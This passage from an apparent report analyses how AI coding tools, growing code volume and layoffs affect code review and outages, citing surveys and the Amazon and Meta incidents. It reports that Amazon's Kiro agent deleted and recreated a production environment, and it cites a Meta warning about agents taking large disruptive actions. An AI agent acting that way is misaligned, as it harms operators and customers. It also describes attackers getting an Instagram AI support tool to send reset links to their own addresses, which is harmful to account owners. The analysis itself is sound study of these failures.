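Reviewers' load also depends on how complicated the code is. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), He, Miller and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design to study open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. According to the summary in *Agentic Much?* (2026), the projects produced code faster in the first two months, but over time their code became more complex and drew more warnings from static analysis, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it.

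Warnings are not necessarily defects, and many are harmless, but the finding still matters because the experiment by Singh and colleagues showed that complicated code is harder to review. If the gain in speed fades after two months but the complexity remains, each change will still take more work to review after the extra output has ended.

The Cursor result is compatible with *Echoes of AI*, in which Borg and colleagues found no maintainability penalty. Their experiment looked at single pieces of code, whereas the Cursor study followed whole projects, where small complications can build up over many changes. The Cursor study also covered an early generation of AI tools, and newer models may write simpler code or tidy up existing code when asked.

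More code can also concentrate work on a few people. Xu and colleagues (2025), cited by He and colleagues, found that the output AI added left more of the maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. A company in that position would lose much more review capacity if one of those reviewers left than if an average engineer did.

### What happened to staff in these studies

None of these studies isolates the effect of layoffs. At the company with the doubling target, review coverage fell from 89% to 68% even though the number of reviewers grew by half. This is good evidence that growth in code can overwhelm review on its own. The data don't show what would have happened if the company had cut reviewers, but the strain would probably have been worse with more code per reviewer.

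Chen and Stratton examined employment as a possible result of adopting AI, not as a cause of weaker review. In the August version of their paper, they found no significant effect. For agents, their data rule out an average fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment, measured from LinkedIn profiles. The estimate for engineers is less precise and rules out only an average fall of more than 13.8%, so they could have missed a 10% fall. An average near zero is also compatible with deep cuts at some firms and hiring at others.

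The evidence on earlier coding assistants is more precise. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 large companies that already stored their code on GitHub when GitHub launched its Copilot assistant for businesses in January 2023. Each company reviewed its GitHub contract on a schedule set before Copilot existed, and the review was a convenient time to buy it. A year after their reviews, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs. Because the timing was unrelated to a company's staffing plans, comparing the two groups gives unusually good evidence about whether Copilot caused changes in staffing.

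Companies that adopted Copilot because of the timing cut their technical hiring by an estimated 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Raymond and Dillon found no meaningful change in departures and no change in total technical staff during the first year. So during the study period, which ended in June 2025, AI led these companies to hire fewer people but not to lay people off. Most of the growth in coding agents came after that period, as did the layoffs of 2026.

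Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. This difference is better evidence for the concern about the supply of future reviewers than a general fall in hiring, which could have other causes. Raymond and Dillon estimate that a wider contraction in technical jobs, unrelated to Copilot, explains at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022. The companies also filled fewer experienced engineering jobs from outside, but as many as before with their own staff. Perhaps knowledge of a company's own systems becomes more valuable when AI can write the code, in which case losing that knowledge would also do more harm.

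The Jellyfish data could support a more direct test of how layoffs affect code review, because they link staff records to reviews. A researcher could find companies that cut engineers and compare how quickly and thoroughly people reviewed changes, before and after the cut, in code that lost familiar reviewers and code that kept them. Because engineers within a company would have access to the same AI tools, this would isolate the effect of losing reviewers better than a comparison between companies could. The main difficulty is that managers don't choose at random whom to lay off. They may cut teams whose products they plan to abandon, and it would be sensible to review that code less.

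## What reviewers themselves report

Reviewers may know why they approved a change without comment, which the records can't show. In the fullest attempt to ask them, Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at one large company and surveyed 2,590. They don't name the company, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft and they write "our company".

The researchers picked 17 of the interviewees because they had commented on the most pull requests, and most of the others because of how they used AI. For the survey, they emailed 28,130 people, randomly sampled from those who had commented on the company's code platform in the previous six weeks. Between 29 July and 21 August 2026, 9% gave usable answers and 6% finished the questionnaire. The median respondent had ten years of experience and spent six to ten hours a week on review.

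A random sample is much better than a poll of volunteers, but 91% of the people in this one didn't respond. Annoyed reviewers may have been more likely to answer, or the most overloaded may have had no time. The sample also leaves out anyone who spent those six weeks approving changes without commenting, so it probably misses some of the least careful reviewers. Only people who had reviewed code professionally before AI got the questions comparing reviews then and now. About 240 to 320 people answered most of these questions, from memory.

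### More changes, less careful reading

Of the 825 people who answered the question, 56% said keeping up with the volume and pace of review had become harder since authors began using AI, 22% said it had become easier, and the rest saw no change. The table shows how often respondents met particular problems, and whether they met them more or less often than before.

| Problem | At least half the time now | More often than before | Less often |
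|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain a change when asked | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Their own review was less thorough than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The code looked right but was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| There was too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| Replies or revisions did not address their comments | 14% | 24% | 31% |
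| The description lacked necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

The result on subtly wrong code is the most relevant to escaped defects, but it is imprecise. With 308 answers, sampling error alone could put the 14-point gap anywhere from about 5 to 23 points. Reviewers can also report only faults that somebody eventually noticed. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but broke the way people usually view their email, which the team realized only after merging it. If reviewers are reading less thoroughly, the number of faults they miss may have grown faster than the number they report.

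Reviewers may report some problems "more often" partly because they review more changes. Someone who reviews twice as many changes will see twice as many subtle faults even if the fault rate stays the same. This can't explain why other problems became rarer.

Some interviewees had asked the engineers who submitted odd pieces of code about them, and learned that the AI had written the code and the engineers had left it in. As a result, reviewers can no longer read a trusted colleague's code lightly. One said that every pull request now needs the same scrutiny "as if an intern has written the code". Each change therefore takes longer to read, and the number of changes is also rising.

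Of the 322 people asked about fatigue, 56% agreed that review drained them more than before and 24% disagreed. 53% said they had less patience and focus for it, and 19% disagreed. The agreement figures are probably somewhat inflated, because people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Fatigue also differs from the complacency in the flight-simulator experiments, because many of these reviewers know they are reading less carefully than they want to.

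### What has not become worse

Reviewers who said evidence of testing had become scarcer did not outnumber those who said it had become more common. Reviewers reported fewer ignored comments, fewer repeated mistakes and much better descriptions. They saw no clear change in how often code broke the codebase's conventions.

AI makes tests and descriptions easy to produce, which probably explains some of this. But interviewees complained that AI-written tests sometimes checked nothing useful, and the survey question covered only whether there was adequate evidence of testing. Authors may also understand their code less even though the descriptions are better, because an agent can clearly explain code that the author has never read. Reviewers who take a good description as a sign of a careful author will sometimes be wrong.

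The interviewees were gloomier than the survey respondents about ignored comments and repeated mistakes. Newman and colleagues suggest this is because the interviewees had heavier review loads and some worked with old code that AI handles badly. The survey better represents the typical reviewer. But the busiest reviewers handle a disproportionate share of the changes, so the person reviewing a typical change may be under more strain than the typical survey respondent.

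### A move toward design

Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the shift where AI had already fixed minor faults. Others had made it because they no longer had time to read every line.

Part of the shift may also replace design conversations that used to happen earlier. Among respondents, 44% said authors now discuss design less before submitting code, while 20% disagreed. Rejecting a design wastes more work if the reviewer first sees it when the code is finished, although this matters less when an agent can rewrite the code in an hour.

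A reviewer who is thinking about the design of the gift-card feature is more likely to ask what happens to refunds, but less likely to notice that two simultaneous purchases can both read the old balance, because noticing that takes close attention to a few lines. Shifting reviewers' attention to design is therefore worthwhile only if automated review reliably catches these line-level faults.

### What developers argue in public

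*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* draws on a much wider range of workplaces. Its researchers collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads and had an AI model label the claims in a random sample of 3,100. They used the labels to build, largely by hand, a theory with 26 factors and 67 causal links between them. The theory describes mechanisms that developers believe in, but doesn't show how many developers hold each belief or how common each mechanism is.

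In this theory, reviewers skim when their workload is heavy, and the polish of AI-written code makes them less wary. Reviewers who distrust AI read more closely. Skimming also makes later reviews worse, because reviewers who skim learn less about the code. If this is right, a layoff that overloads the remaining reviewers also gradually makes them less capable, so the damage would grow even if the volume of code stayed constant.

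The writers disagree about whether automated review improves quality and security, and about whether strict review policies slow teams down. The researchers think the effect on speed depends on the policy. Requiring a person to approve only the risky changes should shorten waits, while requiring approval for every change should lengthen them.

The researchers turned to public writing because their own analysis of GitHub data showed agents' pull requests getting independent review either more or less often than people's, depending on whether the person who started the agent counted as a reviewer or as the author. Companies that sell review tools wrote some of the articles, AI may have written others, and enthusiasts and people with grievances post more than everyone else. The researchers present the theory as untested.

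The survey by Newman and colleagues supports the link between heavier load and less thorough reading. It gives less support to the complaint that AI-written code arrives without any record of its purpose, since 31% of respondents said they lacked information about the author's intent more often than before and 33% said less often. Respondents were also split on whether review had become less useful for maintaining their understanding of the codebase (43% agreed and 38% disagreed).

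### Does AI help reviewers keep up?

Of the respondents Newman and colleagues asked about using AI for review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made their reviews worse. Similarly, 68% said it had made them faster and 11% said it had made them slower. Yet people who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't, with a correlation of 0.16.

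This doesn't show that AI fails to help, because overloaded reviewers have the most reason to use it. Suppose one reviewer gets 10 changes a week and rates the difficulty of keeping up at 4 out of 10. Another gets 30 changes and would rate it at 9 without AI, but rates it at 7 with AI. The AI user still reports more difficulty, even though AI helped her. One interviewee built a review agent after realizing that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews.

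The comparison has other weaknesses. AI is so widespread at the company that only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so even people who don't use it themselves usually see its comments. A reviewer who saves time may also receive more changes to review and so stay as busy as before. The researchers asked one group about speed and quality and another about difficulty, so they couldn't check whether the people who felt faster also found it easier to keep up.

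The favourable ratings are weak evidence too, since reviewers seldom learn what they missed. Of the respondents, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that, after relying on AI, they hadn't read the change closely enough themselves. A company could get much better evidence by giving a new review tool to randomly chosen teams and comparing their waiting times and escaped defects with those of the other teams.

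### The remedies reviewers prefer

Newman and colleagues also asked which remedies people had used or seen, and which two of those had helped most. The table leaves out some of the less popular remedies and all those that rely on AI review.

| Remedy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change first | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers more about the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
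| Write down unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Have managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Require a change to be ready before review | 41% | 15% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Block changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Offer training or sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% |

Among the remedies that use AI, respondents' top choice was for authors to run an AI review before asking a person to review the code. This remedy and the top one in the table both move work from the reviewer to the author, who can fix problems with the least effort. But an author with an output target may not want to spend time on self-review, and one who misunderstood the task will probably repeat the misunderstanding when reviewing. One engineering manager reruns the AI review himself to check whether his engineers did it.

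Assigning more people or hours did surprisingly badly. Only about a third of those who had seen it put it in their top two, compared with about two-thirds for self-review. This doesn't show that the number of reviewers hardly matters, because the question combined people with hours, and newly assigned reviewers may not know the code. The benefit of adding such reviewers is also a poor guide to the harm from losing experienced ones.

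Respondents valued time more when asked about their own habits. They ranked setting aside more hours for review equal to reading selectively within a change, and just above reviewing a smaller part of the codebase. A layoff makes it harder to review a smaller part, because each remaining reviewer has to cover more of the code. It also limits what a company can write down, since some unwritten knowledge leaves with the people who had it. All these rankings record what people felt had helped, and nobody measured whether the remedies reduced defects.

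### Surveys that report outages

Industry surveys have produced more alarming figures. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of engineering leaders said their organization had had at least one outage or other production incident "linked to" AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey was conducted in July and August 2026 among 300 senior leaders at large American and British companies with complex codebases and mission-critical software. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran it for Undo, which sells debugging tools, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

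The 81% figure doesn't fully support either headline. An incident can be "linked to" AI tools without AI having caused it, and the figure doesn't compare failure rates before and after companies adopted AI. It also counts one minor incident the same as ten serious outages.

A company with a lot of AI-written code would probably report an incident caused by that code even if it were as reliable as human-written code. Suppose AI wrote 42% of a company's code, the average in Sonar's survey, and faulty code caused three incidents in six months. If each line of code were equally likely to be at fault, whether AI or a human wrote it, the chance that AI-written code caused at least one of the incidents would be about 80% (1 − 0.58³).

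Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* describes a March 2026 survey of 500 American engineers and engineering leaders for Qodo, which sells AI code review. The 89% figure covers any "AI-related production incident", while only one in four organizations had a complete outage that AI-generated code directly caused.

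The results may also depend on which companies were surveyed. In Undo's survey, 79% of leaders said their releases were no faster than before AI. In a 2025 survey by Harness, another software vendor, 63% of organizations said they shipped code faster, according to CIO Influence. Undo's survey concentrated on complex systems, where AI may help less, but Undo also had a commercial reason to look for customers with debugging problems.

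Undo's respondents also said that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their engineers fully understand it. This bears more directly on oversight than the outage figure, but it is an estimate by senior leaders, who may not read much of the code themselves. An organization could check it by running the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues recommend on a random sample of recently merged changes, and could repeat them after a layoff.

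## Amazon and Meta, which cut staff while AI wrote more of the code

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Amazon and Meta each laid off thousands of people while pressing their engineers to use AI. Both companies also had failures serious enough to make the news. Leaked documents and official statements describe those failures in more detail than the outage surveys do.

At least four things could have contributed. AI-written code may contain more faults than code that people write. Even if it doesn't, a company that makes more changes has more chances to break something. If experienced engineers leave, those who remain may miss more faults and take longer to notice and repair a failure. Release controls may also be weak, so that one bad change or command can damage a whole system. These controls include required approvals, gradual release and limits on what a person or program may alter. Of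 the four factors, a layoff directly affects only staffing, but overworked staff may also neglect the release controls.

### Amazon's job cuts and outages

Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers, mostly middle managers, in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Andy Jassy, the chief executive, had told staff in June 2025 that AI would let the company operate with fewer people, but he later attributed the October cuts to culture.

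In mid-December, between these two rounds of cuts, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, stopped working. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the interruption, reported that it lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary of their account, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

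Much larger failures hit Amazon's shop in March 2026. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and the company lost about 120,000 orders, according to NDTV, which relays a Business Insider report on internal documents. The documents list Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, as part of the cause. On 5 March, Amazon lost another 6.3 million orders after someone released a change without formal documentation and approval. For about six hours, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. NDTV links Q only to the smaller failure on 2 March.

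Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the shop's technology, put the outages on the agenda of a meeting on 10 March. News of the meeting quickly became a story about AI. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, posted that Amazon was "holding a mandatory meeting about AI breaking its systems", and Elon Musk replied with a warning (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon says the meeting was a regular weekly one about operations.

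### What Amazon disputes

Amazon published two rebuttals of the Financial Times, one about the December incident and one about the shop outages. The table compares its replies with the press reports.

| Question | Press reports | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI cause the December outage? | Engineers let Kiro act without human intervention | A person set the access permissions wrongly, which could happen with any tool |
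| Did AI tools disrupt AWS a second time? | Employees described a second disruption involving AI | The other event happened outside AWS |
| How many shop outages involved AI tools? | AI-assisted changes contributed to a "trend of incidents" | One |
| Did AI-written code cause any of them? | Early reports suggested that it did | No |
| Must senior engineers now approve AI-assisted changes by less senior ones? | Yes | No |

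Amazon and the Financial Times disagree less than they seem to about how many outages involved AI, because they are counting over different periods. Amazon is describing a few outages within one week, while the Financial Times was describing a document about a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. It is possible that only one incident that week involved AI, even if several had since the summer.

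The newspaper saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had removed a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting. Amazon may have been hiding an embarrassing finding, or the first draft may have blamed AI without good evidence. Roytburg also cites a note, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. This suggests that managers saw AI as a risk, whatever had caused the outages that week.

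In the one case that Amazon accepts, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless calls the cause "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems let one team's mistake spread too far. That description is strained, because the advice came from an AI tool, but a person could have read the same wiki page and made the same mistake. The best protection might have been a colleague who knew the page was out of date, and companies lose that kind of knowledge when experienced people leave. Amazon did not say in its statement whether such a colleague had left.

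Amazon's denial that AI-written code was involved is consistent with the leaked phrase, because an engineer can write a change by hand after asking an AI tool for advice. The denial's reliability depends on how well Amazon can trace AI-written code, which may leave no record of its origin. Still, Amazon has access to the incident reports and made a specific public claim. The leaks published so far don't identify any AI-written code that caused an outage.

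The dispute over senior approval may also be about wording. According to the Financial Times, Treadwell wrote in an email that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Fortune that there was no such requirement. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that never took effect, or the newspaper may have misread him. Either way, internal documents describe stricter approval for the most important systems of Amazon's online shop, whether or not an engineer used AI.

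### Ninety days of stricter review

For 90 days, the new rules covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. Two people had to review each change, and the engineer had to record it in an internal tool for documentation and approval. An automated system also checked changes against Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and promised longer-lasting safeguards, some using fixed rules and others using AI agents.

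A second reviewer should help most if both reviewers read the change independently, since individual reviewers in the experiments often missed different faults. But the rule also takes a lot of reviewers' time. Suppose reviewing these systems took up 45% of the reviewers' available time when each change needed one reviewer. Requiring two would double that to 90%. If each review takes an hour, the average wait would rise from about 50 minutes to nine hours, according to the queueing formula used earlier. Amazon added this work less than two months after its second round of layoffs.

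Limiting the rule to 335 systems keeps that burden down and puts the extra attention where a fault does the most damage. The documentation requirement addresses the 5 March outage more directly, because a second reviewer can't catch a fault in a change that never goes through review. A drop in outages during the 90 days would be weak evidence that either measure worked, because Amazon introduced them after an exceptionally bad week and most weeks would have been better anyway. Engineers may also have put off risky changes until after the rules were due to expire in early June.

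Amazon had tightened human review earlier, after the December incident, when it began to require peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. So twice within a few months, the company responded to failures by asking for more of its engineers' time while it was cutting its workforce.

### Which causes fit the Amazon outages

Weak release controls are the best-supported explanation for these incidents. They appear in Amazon's account of December, when someone had set permissions too broadly, in its account of the engineer whose mistake spread too far, and in the internal explanation of the 5 March outage. This evidence does not rule out AI as a contributing cause, since Kiro used the broad permissions to delete the environment.

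There is little evidence that faulty AI-written code caused the outages. The growing number of code changes is a more plausible cause, because NDTV reports that AI had let Amazon's engineers release more code and that this had caused problems in review. But NDTV gives no figures for the number of changes or the time reviewers had.

Amazon's recent layoffs can't have started the trend of incidents, although the company also cut more than 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023. According to Treadwell, the trend began in the third quarter of 2025, and the first of these two rounds of layoffs didn't start until October. The recent cuts could still have made the later outages more likely or slowed the repairs. Judging that would require knowing who used to maintain the checkout system and how many of those people had left by March. The company-wide total of 30,000 job cuts is a poor substitute, particularly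 as the October cuts fell mainly on managers.

### Meta's plan to shrink its teams

Meta considered much deeper cuts than it made. Katie Paul's investigation for Reuters, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), describes Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation, which Zuckerberg and his senior executives devised in January 2026. AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would supervise it. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, moving some people to new units and laying off others. One human-resources executive expected the layoffs to be at least as large as Meta's cuts of around 25% three years earlier.

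Meta planned to cut staff in two waves, in May and November. On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second wave, and the next day Meta laid off about 10% of its staff, or roughly 8,000 people. Reuters could not establish why he called it off, but disappointment with AI agents may have been part of the reason. In July he told staff that agents had not improved as quickly over the previous four months as he had expected, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*.

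The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and replace the work* reports that Meta confirmed the two waves and the 60% figure. But Meta said the figure came from scenarios for certain teams, that the exercise excluded several major units, and that it never meant to cut 60% of the company. It also said leaders had cancelled the second wave before deciding how many jobs to cut. Meta declined to comment on the internal data about code and incidents.

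Part of the plan went ahead. Product teams of 10 to 20 specialists were to become "pods" of three to five people, and at least 11 units had adopted pods by June. Such small teams have trouble responding to failures, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers. He argues that a team needs at least six engineers to share on-call duty, which means being available at any hour to respond to alarms. In a pod of four, each person would be on call every fourth week, or every third week if one of them resigned. This would strain the team even if AI wrote flawless code, because failures also come from other sources, such as hardware and outside services.

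### Which months Meta's figures cover

Four internal figures from Meta have appeared in many headlines, usually next to the layoffs.

| Measure | Change from a year earlier | Source inside Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | up 220% | June 2026 post by the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | up 36% | the same post |
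| Major technical and security incidents | up 40% | internal data, date not reported |
| Time spent dealing with those incidents | up 70% | internal data, date not reported |

Bosworth wrote his post in early June, according to *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工* (Tina, 2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters findings. His figures can therefore include at most about two weeks after the 20 May layoffs. Almost all the growth in code came before the layoffs.

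The incidents are harder to date. The Next Web mentions the 40% rise directly after an April post, which warned that unchecked agents were performing "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". If the incident figures also come from April, the May layoffs did not contribute to the rise, but if Meta compiled them in the summer, the layoffs might explain some of it. Tina doesn't date the figures either, yet presents the extra incidents as following the layoffs. The known warnings came before the layoffs. Infrastructure teams were reporting signs of poor reliability in March.

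If code changes rose to 3.2 times their former number while major incidents rose to 1.4 times, incidents per change fell by about 56%. Each change may have become safer, or Meta may have been making many trivial changes that couldn't break much. The number of major incidents per new feature that reached users hardly changed (1.40 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 1.03), though both totals rose. These comparisons are rough because the 220% increase in code changes covers only internal platforms and infrastructure, while the incidents seem to come from the whole company.

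The average major incident also took about 21% more staff time (1.7 ÷ 1.4). Perhaps the engineers knew less about the code they had to repair, either because AI had written it or because their experienced colleagues had gone. Incidents may instead have become more severe, or managers may have sent more people to each one. Whatever the cause, engineers can't review code during the extra time they spend restoring services.

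Meta's incentives probably account for some of the gap between code and features. By the end of 2025, Meta wanted AI agents to assist with 55% of code changes on its central product teams, and some infrastructure engineers had targets of up to 80%, according to SightsIn Plus. Gergely reports that managers also considered each engineer's AI use when judging performance, so engineers started using it to raise their usage numbers. But some of the gap is harmless, since an improvement to an internal platform may be valuable without appearing as a feature.

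The April warning also describes a risk that code review can't address. An agent that changes a running system directly, as Kiro reportedly did at Amazon, may never open a pull request, so no reviewer sees the change beforehand. Limits on what agents may do without a person's permission would help more than extra reviewers.

### Engineers who stayed at Meta but changed jobs

Meta's product and infrastructure teams lost staff to transfers as well as layoffs. From late April, Meta ordered many engineers to move to a unit that produces training data for its AI models. They write programming tasks and tests, then judge the code that AI models produce in response. Gergely estimates that the unit had about 6,500 people, of whom 4,000 to 5,000 were software engineers. The Next Web reports that Meta moved a total of 7,000 people into AI roles.

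Meta had about 25,000 engineers, so the transfers affected 16% to 20% of them. If the layoffs affected another 10%, none of whom had already been transferred, then 26% to 30% of Meta's engineers left their ordinary work within about a month. Counting only layoffs would miss most of this loss.

Some teams lost more engineers than others. In June, Gergely wrote that core teams had lost 30% to 50% of their engineers to the new unit, with infrastructure and security teams among the worst hit. In a later article, he put transfers from infrastructure and product teams at 20% to 30%. The lower range fits his company-wide total better, so the higher one probably describes the hardest-hit teams. His figures come from engineers inside Meta, and angry engineers from those teams have the most reason to talk to him.

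Even so, the growth in code would outweigh the loss of staff. If 28% of the engineers left and the number of changes stayed at 3.2 times its old level, the rest would each have about 4.4 times as many changes to handle as before, compared with 3.2 times if nobody had left. The calculation applies the growth on internal platforms to every team and treats all engineers as equal. Gergely says that some of those transferred were among the best on their teams, and that teams lost critical knowledge of their systems when they left.

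A transfer should do less harm than a layoff, because the engineer still works for the company and former colleagues can ask for help. How much this helps depends on whether the new job leaves the engineer time to answer and whether the engineer stays. Gergely describes the work as repetitive and unpopular, and many experienced people were looking for jobs elsewhere. On interviewing.io, an interview-preparation service for engineers, sign-ups from Meta rose sharply in May compared with a year earlier.

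The prospect of layoffs could also have weakened review before anyone left. Reuters reported on 20 April that Meta would cut 10% of its staff a month later, and Meta confirmed it. Gergely says that engineers then worried that low AI use would count against them, and that most people on the depleted teams were merging AI-written code that only another AI had reviewed. If he is right, the planned layoffs contributed to silent approval or to no human review during the month before they took effect. An analysis that begins on 20 May would then count the weakened review as part of the "before" period and understate the harm.

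### The Instagram breach

At the end of May, Meta discovered that attackers had been taking over Instagram accounts by asking an AI support tool to send password reset links to the attackers' own email addresses. One of the accounts had belonged to the Obama White House. Attackers may have taken over as many as 20,225 accounts, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*. Meta treats that number as an upper limit because the rightful owners may have requested some resets themselves. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, were safe from this attack.

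Gergely attributes the breach to AI-written code that only an AI had reviewed and to the loss of staff from the security teams. Instagram's trust and safety team had lost about half its people to the new unit and to layoffs. He says the faulty change looked like one of the many that no person had read, but does not say that records showed this. Tina goes further and writes that the first layoffs led to the incident ten days later.

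Attackers began using the flaw around 17 April, more than a month before the layoffs, and also before the large transfers in late April and the news of the coming cuts. Whoever wrote and approved the faulty code did so even earlier, so none of those events can explain why the defect got through.

The layoffs could help explain why the breach lasted so long. Six weeks passed between the first known attacks and the day Meta noticed, and for most of that time the team that watches for such attacks was shrinking. The breach averaged about 460 accounts a day, far too few to affect overall statistics for a service with around two billion users. Someone would have had to look specifically for resets that went to unfamiliar addresses. A full team might have done so in the first week, but Gergely offers no evidence of how quickly the team used to catch similar attacks.

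According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), which it sent to the attorney general of Nebraska, the AI tool worked as intended, but a bug in separate code meant that the system didn't check that the address belonged to the account. Meta doesn't say in the notice whether AI wrote that code or whether a person reviewed it. Reviewers can easily overlook a missing check, as most did with the negative vacation days, so a fully staffed company could have missed the bug too. But checking who owns an address is basic to any password reset, and a security specialist who read the code might well have asked about it.

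The layoffs could therefore have affected only the detection and repair of this flaw. AI-written code remains a plausible cause of the flaw itself, and anonymous accounts support this. Reviewers may have had too little time because the number of changes had grown, but nobody has published what review this change received. The release controls clearly failed. A test that requested a reset link using somebody else's address would have exposed the bug before any attacker found it.

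### Why incidents are hard to attribute

Removing either the agent or its broad permissions might have prevented the deletion in Amazon's December outage. The Financial Times, which emphasized the agent, and Amazon, which emphasized the permissions, can therefore both be right about the cause. Amazon argued that any tool or person could have done the same damage, which shows that the permissions were dangerous. But a person with the same access might have been much less likely to delete a whole environment, so the agent may still have made a difference. According to the April post at Meta, agents do things on a scale that people probably wouldn't.

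This approach favours causes that investigators can see. A log records which program deleted a file and whose permission allowed it, but not the objection that a laid-off engineer would have raised. Even honest investigators will therefore tend to blame tools, permissions and individual mistakes, and to undercount the effect of missing staff.

Counting incidents avoids having to explain each one, but, as with the outage surveys, the totals mean little without a figure for how much of the work involved AI. A 40% rise at Meta could easily be chance if major incidents went from 10 to 14, but probably not if they went from 100 to 140. Counts may also rise because a company worried about reliability starts to record incidents it would once have ignored.

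Meta's staffing changes might allow a better test, similar to the one the Jellyfish data could support. British law requires consultation before large layoffs, and Gergely heard that when it ended, several infrastructure and security teams in the UK learned they would lose nobody. Meta could compare incidents before and after May in the systems those teams run and in similar systems whose teams lost people. But managers may have spared those teams because their systems were already in trouble, which would make the cuts elsewhere look less harmful than they were.

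## What earlier staff cuts did to software and safety

Cases from before AI wrote much of companies' code can show what losing engineers does when the volume of code isn't also growing rapidly. Most of the research covers turnover in general, including resignations and retirements. A layoff removes many people at once and managers choose who goes, so it could do more or less harm than the same number of resignations.

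### Departures and defects

In 2010, Audris Mockus studied a large telephone-switching product at Avaya. He tested whether defects reported by customers were linked to recent organizational changes, as well as to characteristics of the code, the changes to it and its developers. Code was more likely to have these defects if people working on it had recently left, while the arrival of newcomers made no difference. Aranda (2011), in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, suggests that newcomers did no harm because they start with simple tasks. He adds that organizational change explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, although technical complexity mattered more.

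Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015) say in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* that layoffs were common at Avaya at the time. They applied much the same model to Google's Chrome browser, whose team was growing quickly, and got the opposite result for departures. In *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Palyart and colleagues (2015) examined five open-source projects and identified the bug fixes by hand.

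| Study | Setting | Where more people had left | Where more people had joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mockus | Avaya, during layoffs and outsourcing | More defects | No clear difference |
| Donadelli and colleagues | Chrome, during rapid growth | Fewer defects | Fewer defects |
| Foucault and colleagues | Five open-source projects | No clear difference | More bug fixes |

The findings may differ largely because the studies covered different kinds of departure. In the open-source projects, at least 80% of developers at any time were newcomers or leavers, so many of those who left had probably never known the code well. The null result is also imprecise. For Jenkins, one of the five projects, the correlation between leavers' earlier activity and later bug fixes could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.51.

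Avaya is the closest match to a company that lays off experienced staff, and departures there were associated with more defects. But Avaya was also outsourcing work, which may have left developers working on unfamiliar code whether or not anyone left. Data from one product can't separate the effects of departures from those of outsourcing.

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) studied a much larger sample, the 3,404 binaries (program files) that make up Microsoft's Windows Vista. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, they tried to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the first six months after release. Their model used eight measures of the organization behind each binary, such as how many engineers had edited it and how many of those had since left Microsoft. They fitted the model to two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest.

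A model based on who worked on each binary was correct for 86% of the binaries it marked as failure-prone, and it found 84% of all the failure-prone ones. A model based on how much the code had changed was correct for 79% and found 80%, and one based on the code's complexity was correct for 79% and found 66%. Who worked on a binary therefore predicted its failures better than its complexity did.

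The paper doesn't show how much harm departures did, because it reports the accuracy of all eight measures together. A binary that hundreds of people have edited will also have more former engineers among its editors, and it may fail because too many people edited it rather than because some of them left.

### The truck factor

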